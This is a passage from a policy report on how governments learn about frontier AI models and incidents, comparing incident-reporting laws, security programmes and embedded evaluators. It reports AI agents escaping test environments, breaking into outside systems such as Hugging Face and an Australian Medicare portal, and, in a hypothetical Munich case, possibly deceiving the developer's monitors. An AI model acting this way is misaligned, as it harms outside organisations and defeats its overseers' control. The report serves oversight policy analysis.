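It is unclear how far all this applies to a model used only inside the company. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and its preamble generally excludes models used for purely internal processes. However, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes everything the developer later does to it. A company that had released one version of a model and was still training the next from the same base would therefore find it hard to argue that the next version was outside the Commission's oversight. A company that had trained an entirely new model and not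 shared it with anyone outside would have a better case.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on frontier developers. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), these are risks of incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause losses above $1 billion through theft or damage.

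Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
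- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours. Some summaries, including Goodwin (2025), imply that this report also goes to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, instead requires disclosure to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police. The office responsible for tracking AI accidents might therefore learn of the most urgent ones up to two weeks after the police do.

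SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. This is one of the few compulsory sources of information about unreleased models anywhere, but the state receives only summaries, and only of the assessments that the company decided to make.

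Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025). The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from public records requests (Sidley). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised, aggregated annual report on incidents. The state may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments are not listed as recipients (Goodwin).

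New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CalMatters counts Illinois, whose law is SB 315, among the states with similar rules.

### South Korea and Britain

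South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Larger foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a representative there. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them.

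The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting a particular accident, and it is doubtful whether it covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. A company that ignores a corrective order, or fails to appoint a representative, risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Even that risk was small in 2026, because the ministry had promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The South Korean government could not have used this law to make Anthropic hand over Mythos while KISA was waiting for a place in Project Glasswing.

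Britain's government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. It has relied on voluntary agreements instead, and the AI Security Institute has no legal right to access a model. Britain has still published some of the best information about frontier models' hacking abilities, although it has no power to demand that information from developers.

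| Instrument | What the developer discloses | To whom and when | Models used only internally | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Access to models above a classified threshold | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before trusted partners | Only if the developer offers them | No penalty |
| CAISI agreements | Models, often with fewer safeguards | CAISI, before and after release | Yes, if the developer submits them | No published penalty |
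| White House accord | Findings of internal teams and auditors | The company's own board | Yes, from training onwards | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Notice of large models, documents, serious incidents, access for evaluation | The Commission, on request; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code | Uncertain | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, critical incidents, risk summaries | The public and the emergency office; incidents within 15 days | Yes, in summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
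| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and incidents | An office in the financial regulator; incidents within 72 hours | Broadly as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results of risk management | The science ministry | Doubtful | Up to 30 million won, with a grace period |

### A break-in during a test

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a Californian developer discovers that one of its unreleased models has broken into the servers of a software firm in Munich and copied some customer records. The model got out of its test environment while the company was testing how well it could hack. Nobody was hurt and no service stopped. The developer sells other models in Europe and has signed the EU's code of practice.

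In California, the developer would check the incident against the four kinds that must be reported. Nobody stole the model's weights. The company lost control of the model, but no one was killed or injured. The damage is nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth kind is deception, and the model may have hidden its actions from the company's monitors. However, deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the statute excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. The developer's lawyers would probably conclude that the company had nothing to report.

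This is close to what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover that attack, according to the headline of *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If the Munich break-in had injured someone, the developer would have had until 22 December to disclose it.

The EU has the best claim to a report. The copied customer records matter because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. Under the code, the developer would have until 12 December to tell the AI Office, five days after learning of its model's involvement. But the developer could argue that the Act doesn't yet apply, because it has never placed this model on the market. That argument is weaker if the model is a further-trained version of one already on sale.

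The EU's data protection regulation also requires the Munich firm to notify its data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach that puts people at risk. The firm can't do so until it notices the intrusion or someone tells it, and neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's incident rule requires the developer to warn the victim.

| Authority | Must the developer report? | Latest date |
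|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | No, under the order or the accord | None |
| California | Probably not | None |
| New York | No, the law is not yet in force | None |
| European Commission | Yes, if the Act covers the model | 12 December |
| South Korea | No deadline for a single incident | None |
| Britain | No AI law applies | None |

If the victim were in Melbourne instead, Australia's government would have no direct right under any of these AI laws to hear from the developer. It would depend on the developer's goodwill, or on another government that had received a report and could pass it on. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal was such a case.

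Deadlines would have helped only a little there. OpenAI noticed the intrusion sometime in August and told Australia on 10 September. If notice had been required within 15 days of discovery, Australia would have heard at most 25 days sooner, and no sooner if OpenAI noticed after 26 August. With a five-day deadline, it would have heard 5 to 35 days sooner. Neither rule would have shortened the longer delay before OpenAI noticed, because such deadlines start at discovery.

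### Attempts to close the gap

California began to reconsider SB 53 within weeks of the summer's hacks. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to widen the list of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked how the state could require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks. Some of these ideas appeared in SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters.

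OpenAI has also asked for a stricter law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover the Munich case well if developers also had to report what they found.

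The Hugging Face breach prompted a bill in Congress that would not have covered it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and would let the department order them to slow or shut down a system. But it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, using a model that OpenAI had not released.

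Testers routinely provoke models into misbehaving, and the exclusion sensibly spares developers from reporting each instance. But the drafters could have limited it to tests that stay inside the laboratory and don't involve an outsider's system.

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30, and the developer could generally not release it without carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's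 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

A federal law could also leave governments with less information. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of frontier AI, would have barred states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since been revising it to override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

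None of these bills had become law by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which makes compulsory rules more likely, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

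### The case for compulsion

Voluntary schemes work best with companies that have the least to hide. A law applies equally to developers that expect embarrassing results, and it gives officials a right to an answer when they ask. Officials can also infer more from silence under a law, because a developer that fails to report has either had no reportable incident or broken the law.

Requiring disclosure by law also makes companies' answers more reliable. A company that exaggerates its safety in a blog post risks its reputation, whereas a false statement under SB 53 can cost it $1 million, and a misleading answer under the AI Act can cost far more. For a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year, $1 million is a minor expense, and delaying an important launch by a week could easily cost more. California's penalty therefore probably deters companies mainly through the bad publicity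 of a lawsuit, while the EU's fine could be large enough to deter them by itself.

A duty to disclose that applies to all developers also protects honest companies, which may otherwise lose customers if they volunteer bad news while careless rivals keep quiet. This may partly explain why some developers now ask for regulation. In June, OpenAI called for compulsory testing by CAISI before the most powerful models are released. But The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* observes that such tests would also favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Officials can accept the argument for a common duty and still be careful about letting the largest companies draft the rules.

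Voluntary disclosure may also become less adequate over time. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). If so, even a company acting in good faith will understand less of what it discloses. An audit won't solve this, but it adds someone whose job is to look for what the company missed.

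### The case against

Critics say that laws are too slow for AI, and SB 53 is a good example. In 2025, legislators listed the kinds of accidents they feared. By the following summer, models had caused a different kind, and the state was asking its agencies how to rewrite the list. Voluntary agreements have been quicker in some respects, since CAISI could sign one and test a model without waiting for a legislature. But the executive order's voluntary framework took about two months to design, and the public still could not read it weeks later.

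A broad duty to report could also overwhelm officials with reports. Companies will report everything if they face a penalty for reporting too little and none for reporting too much. If the law treated every escape from a test environment as a loss of control, Anthropic's sandbox tests of Mythos 5 alone would have produced about 700 reports (39 percent of some 1,800 tasks). An official would have to search through them to find the one intrusion that reached a hospital. California avoided this problem by setting a very high threshold, which the hacks didn't meet. A threshold based on whether the model reached a system that the developer doesn't own would cover the hacks and still avoid most of the excess reports.

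Governments also need staff who can understand the reports. California sends them to its Office of Emergency Services, which is best known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. To judge a summary that reports little catastrophic risk, its staff would need to know how thoroughly the company had looked for it. The European Commission can also test the model itself, but the legal right to do so can't replace the testing skill that UK AISI has developed without such a right.

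Compulsion could even lead developers to tell governments less than they do now. Developers often give CAISI models without safeguards, and at present a bad result leads to a conversation. Under the American AI Security Act, the same result could delay a launch for months, so the developer would have reason to hand over only what the statute requires and to have lawyers check every answer. The same June order that invites developers to cooperate also directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI. A developer whose model has broken into a company by accident is unlikely to face charges, since the main American hacking offences require intent, but its lawyers may still advise it to say as little as possible.

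This objection is plausible, but it applies more to rules that can block a release than to rules that only require information. Nothing in SB 53 or the AI Act's incident rule prevents a company from working voluntarily with a testing institute. Voluntary testing and mandatory reporting complement each other, because testing gives institutes deep access to the models companies choose to submit, while reporting laws give governments shallow information from every company covered.

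Some critics worry more about the government than about the companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. He was speaking of a voluntary scheme, and a compulsory one would give officials more leverage. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some officials might use that leverage against such companies.

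### Smaller countries

Most governments have no leading developer to regulate at home, and their markets are ones a developer could do without. If South Korea raised its maximum fine to EU levels, an American company might comply, or it might delay releasing its next model there and leave Korean defenders worse off than before. The European Commission can be more confident that companies would comply, because few would give up the whole European market.

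A smaller country may therefore learn more from another government's law than from its own. Anyone, including an official in Seoul or Canberra, can read the safety frameworks that California makes companies publish. The confidential reports are harder to get. California's law makes no provision for sending them abroad, but Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements with it. An Australian agency with such an arrangement might learn of an intrusion that an American company had reported only to the Commission, though the Commission could decide not to share it.

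## What terms would make participation more informative?

A government that joins a developer's security programme accepts terms that the developer wrote. Better terms could help it learn more about unreleased models, accidents and flaws in other people's software, but each would require the developer to give something up. Governments have made similar agreements with technology suppliers, and three of those agreements suggest which terms matter most.

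### Three earlier arrangements

#### Huawei's inspection centre

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where security specialists examined the company's products on the British government's behalf. Huawei paid for the centre. The building in Banbury, Oxfordshire, belonged to a Huawei subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). From 2014 the board, led by British officials, oversaw the centre's work and reported every year to the National Security Adviser.

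The supplier paid the inspectors, who might therefore seem unlikely to criticise it, so the accountants Ernst & Young audited their independence. In its *1st Annual Report*, for 2014–15, the board relied heavily on that audit and concluded that the centre had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security.

Three years later the same arrangement produced a much worse verdict. The board's *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, says the centre had done its technical work properly but the board could give "only limited assurance" about the risks. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the report's finding that inspectors kept discovering individual flaws as well as wider problems of design and process. Li and Soo wrote in the South China Morning Post that the following year's report ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of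 the defects. The inspectors had found poor engineering, which officials looking only for secret back doors might have missed.

But the centre could not establish that Huawei's equipment was safe. BetaNews quotes official advice that there was "no end-to-end integrity of the products as delivered". Inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but they could not be sure that the equipment in British networks ran it. The board also could not make Huawei improve. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* says that in 2020 the board reported limited progress on problems it had identified a year earlier.

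That July, Britain told its phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had restricted Huawei's supply of chips, and even after ten years of British inspection, officials doubted that they could vouch for equipment built with replacement chips.

The centre's record suggests that a supplier can pay for an inspection without controlling its conclusions, provided that officials oversee the inspectors and publish the verdict. Testers of AI models also have to worry that the version they examine may differ from the one on sale. But Huawei put up with years of criticism partly because it wanted to keep selling in Britain, and a frontier developer has less to lose by refusing a country of that size. Inspectors could also expect a given version of Huawei's software to behave much the same from one day to the next, whereas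 the hacking ability a model shows depends on how well testers elicit it.

#### Microsoft's source code

Since 2003, Microsoft's Government Security Program has let governments read the source code of Windows and other products under confidentiality agreements. An agency can look for back doors and learn how a security feature works before relying on it. Participants seldom publish what they find, so outsiders can't tell how much they have learned.

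Letting governments read Windows code certainly didn't lead to the repair of every serious flaw. They had been reading it for more than 20 years when Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system in 2026. The code runs to tens of millions of lines, so governments may have missed the flaws. An intelligence agency might also have found one and kept quiet in order to use it.

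A government agency would learn more from the records around an AI model, such as its test results, training data and monitoring logs, than from inspecting the model's weights. Unlike source code, which programmers write for other programmers to read, the weights are billions of numbers whose meaning even the developer mostly can't explain.

#### Microsoft's early warnings

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, Microsoft tells security firms about flaws shortly before it publishes the patches. Makers of antivirus software and similar products can then protect their customers on the day a patch appears, when attackers start studying it to work out what it fixes.

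The warnings have probably leaked at least once. In 2012 attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared online, and it seemed to match what Microsoft had given members. Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its confidentiality agreement. In July 2025 hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time members learned of its flaws. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details and later stopped giving sample attack code to some Chinese firms, but nobody has publicly proved that there was a leak in this case.

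Leaks become more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a flaw before the patch is out, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with ten recipients and 39 percent with fifty. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but the growing risk explains why Microsoft restricts the details.

Microsoft's programme provides no information about flaws Microsoft hasn't found or about what attackers can do. It also covers a modest number of flaws whose patches are nearly ready. A frontier model can find thousands that nobody has begun to repair, so recipients of its findings would have to keep each one secret for months instead of days.

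### Terms to ask for

#### A right to pass findings on

Members of Anthropic's programme are allowed to share what they find but don't have to, so Germany's BSI might not hear of a flaw that ENISA discovers in German hospitals' software. A better agreement would give public members an explicit right to share findings with their own regulators and named agencies in allied countries. It would also require private members to report serious flaws in vital services to the national cyber security agency.

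More recipients mean more chances of a leak. Agencies could limit the damage by first sending only the product's name, the severity of the flaw and a temporary defence, and sharing the exploit only with the few specialists who need to check it. A developer might still object that companies would stop scanning their software if they expected a regulator to see the results. The US government, which reviews applicants for Anthropic's top tier, might also want a say in which foreign agencies receive the information.

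#### Models without safeguards

The models that members use still block some attacks, so an agency may not learn how far an attacker could get with a flaw. To find out, it would need temporary use of a version of the model without cyber safeguards, which it would run against a copy of its own systems.

This term is expensive and dangerous. The agency would need a sealed test network and staff who know how to contain a model. Even UK AISI has had agents act against real people and organisations during a test. A developer would worry that someone might steal an account, or that a state would use the model for its own attacks. Expiring accounts and supervised sessions at the developer's premises would reduce the risk of theft, but would do little to stop a government that wants to learn how to attack. An agency without specialists would do better to rely on a testing institute's results and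 spend its effort on repairs.

#### Notice of new abilities and accidents

Foreign members could ask for the same promises about jailbreaks, misuse and new models that Anthropic made to American agencies in June. They could also ask to be told when a developer's own agents break into an outside system.

The agreement would have to specify what triggers a notice. If the trigger is a model's launch, a developer can postpone the launch, and so the notice, for months while its staff use the model every day. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. A developer could instead notify members when it first lets a model work as an agent on its internal network. The developer would also have to promise adequate monitoring, since it can report only the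 accidents it notices.

Officials would have to investigate false alarms and keep the notices secret. The developer would reveal its release schedule, which a rival would like to know, and create documents that a court or regulator might later use against it. Many developers would agree more readily to report that a model has crossed a threshold than to explain how they trained it.

#### Freedom to publish

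A developer that can veto publication can allow only flattering results to be published. Other governments then can't learn from the results it withholds, just as they couldn't have learned from UK AISI's tests if UK AISI had kept the results to itself.

The nonprofit evaluator METR obtained terms in October that set a useful precedent. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, so the company had evidently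 moved from its first offer.

An agency would not want to publish unpatched flaws in its own network, so it would mainly need the freedom to publish findings about the model and the company. The developer worries that the evidence for a risk may also be a trade secret. It may also fear an official report more than a nonprofit's, because customers and courts would probably take the official one more seriously.

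#### Guaranteed continuity

South Korea joined Project Glasswing nine days before an American order cast doubt on its access. A contract with the developer could not have protected the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), because the developer had to obey the order. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) therefore recommends that the American government commit to publishing its criteria for restricting models, consulting allies beforehand, exempting them where possible and offering a remedy if access stops.

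An ally may have to make concessions in return for such a promise. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technological cooperation with China in return for a partnership with the United States. Even then, the ally might not fully trust the promise. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

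Developers could offer a more modest form of continuity, such as notice before they retire a model and time to finish work in progress. They might refuse even that if an old model took up chips they needed for a new one.

A government can also prepare in case the guarantee fails. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that it have two independent suppliers and an open-weight model, store the model's weights domestically, and regularly practise switching over. The open-weight model would be a weaker fallback. In the joint British and American assessment in July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its developer also recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so a government would need suitable hardware as well as the weights.

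#### Public funding

If the legislature pays for access, an agency that now relies on a developer's free credits can change suppliers or publish an unfavourable result without risking its budget.

In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) suggest that Congress spend $500 million on matching credits for finding and fixing flaws in critical or widely used systems. Anthropic's April search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the government's share alone would pay for more than 25,000 searches of that size. Long before that many searches were done, every engineer able to repair the flaws would be busy, so most of the money would be better spent on engineers who can check findings and write patches.

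Developers have little reason to turn down a paying customer, but they might object to conditions such as an audit of their prices. They might also prefer to keep giving agencies free credits, so that the agencies stay dependent on their tools.

#### Keeping participants and regulators apart

An official who needs a developer's help may hesitate to fine it. A developer will also tell a security team less if it expects the same people to use the information against it. Governments can reduce both problems by having one body take part in the programme and another enforce the rules. The US Congress did something similar in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency both promoted the nuclear power industry and regulated it.

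Governments have arranged this differently for AI. In the EU, ENISA tests models and the Commission's AI Office enforces the law. South Korea's science ministry negotiated KISA's entry into Glasswing and also enforces the AI Basic Act. The US Commerce Department contains CAISI and issued the June export order.

If the participating team is separate from the regulator, the regulator loses contact with the people who know the models best, and a small country may not have enough specialists for two teams. An agreement could deal with the first problem by requiring the participating team to report serious incidents to the regulator, but not its everyday findings. A developer might welcome the separation but refuse to allow that reporting. It might also oppose the separation itself if it already gets on well with the officials who do both jobs.

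### Who should take the lead?

The rival proposals disagree mainly about who should act first. In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Tews (2026) argues that industry should lead because threats change within hours and rules take far longer. Her main example is Anthropic's decision in May to let Glasswing's partners share their findings. She thinks a federal agency would still have been drafting its comments at that point. She also wants government officials to receive findings continuously, adopt what industry has learned and set minimum standards.

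Anthropic acted quickly, but it was relaxing a restriction in its own programme, which a member of Congress had criticised. OpenAI, by contrast, took at least six weeks to notice what its agent had done in the Australian Medicare case. Companies may be faster than governments at solving problems they have noticed and want to solve. Tews's proposed continuous channel would be valuable under any of these plans, but she does not say what would happen if a company stopped using it.

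In an article published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Kertai and Castro argue that the American government should be a partner from the start. Agencies and developers would test models together against realistic attacks and share intelligence about new techniques. Officials would see how the tests worked as well as the scores, which should make them better judges of a developer's claims. Kertai and Castro don't explain who would decide when the two sides disagreed about a result. Their plan is also limited to the United States, so allies would learn only what Washington passed on.

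Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to do more for defenders who lack the staff to benefit from access alone. Governments would choose the most important defenders, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. National laboratories could first test the tools on digital twins, which are working computer copies of real control systems. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on a similar effort for hospitals.

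Under this plan, a government would learn whether the tools work in an ordinary hospital, which it can't learn from a cyber range or a scan of its own code. The plan would also give powerful tools to many more people, some of whom would be careless. A related proposal from IAPS would have governments supply standard datasets and testing methods, so that officials could compare different developers' figures.

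#### Countries without a frontier developer

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, considers two courses for middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no frontier developer. Each could align with the United States or China and trade data, energy or favourable treatment for access. Or they could coordinate by sharing threat information, forming joint emergency teams and negotiating with the companies as a bloc. Chatham House prefers coordination because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It suggests that countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private channels for emergencies.

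Pooling would make expertise cheaper for each government. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the people to do it cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Ten countries that shared a $50 million institute would pay $5 million each. But a joint institute would still need developers' consent to test closed models, and any member might leave the bloc if a company or the US government offered it a better deal alone. Chatham House argues that a bloc would have some leverage because developers want governments' trust and wish to avoid widespread disruption, though nobody has yet tested how much.

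Woodward and Rogoyski would combine pooling with national capability. They think almost no country can afford to keep up with the leaders in model training, and that most should instead learn to evaluate, contain and run whatever models they can get. Britain already does much of this but could not secure continuous access to American models in June, so Woodward and Rogoyski think its remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic.

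They concede that the June order is a single case and that Washington partly reversed it within weeks. If no similar order follows, a country that spent heavily on fallbacks will have bought some it didn't need. The money spent on testing would still be useful, because officials need to judge models whether or not they lose access to them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators from outside organisations to work within AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". By late November both companies had announced arrangements with very different terms.

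| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams; no veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model tests, simulated attacks and whether models behave as intended | Limited access at an early stage |
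| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | "Deep access", without further definition |

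Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. If that works, evaluators could report on internal models and accidents, which members of a security programme learn little about. METR has broad access at Anthropic, but it still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

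Under OpenAI's arrangements, assessors see even less of what employees see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its promise.

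OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, a rule that could matter a great deal for incidents. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose capable evaluators, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more generally that a company under investigation shouldn't have the final say over much of what investigators examine.

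Time, as well as access, can limit what participants learn. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another organisation had six days on site to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong.

The evaluators are also not equally independent. Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group under a December 2025 agreement, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business. Huawei also paid for its own inspection, but British officials led the board that judged the results. In the AI developers' programmes, the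 developers choose their evaluators.

A government could ask for a role closer to that of the British board, in which it would approve the choice of evaluator, pay for the assessments and receive an unredacted copy of each report. Cyber security agencies would also want the assessments to cover more subjects, because most current ones concern whether models behave as intended and few concern how well they can hack. Developers would probably resist sharing unredacted reports most, especially with a foreign government. Government funding would also raise questions about whether METR and similar evaluators were independent of the state.

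The pilots have not yet shown how much the restrictions matter. If Apollo's team started when OpenAI announced the arrangement on 16 November, its four months will end in mid-March 2027. Apollo has said its two public reports will list the questions it could not assess.
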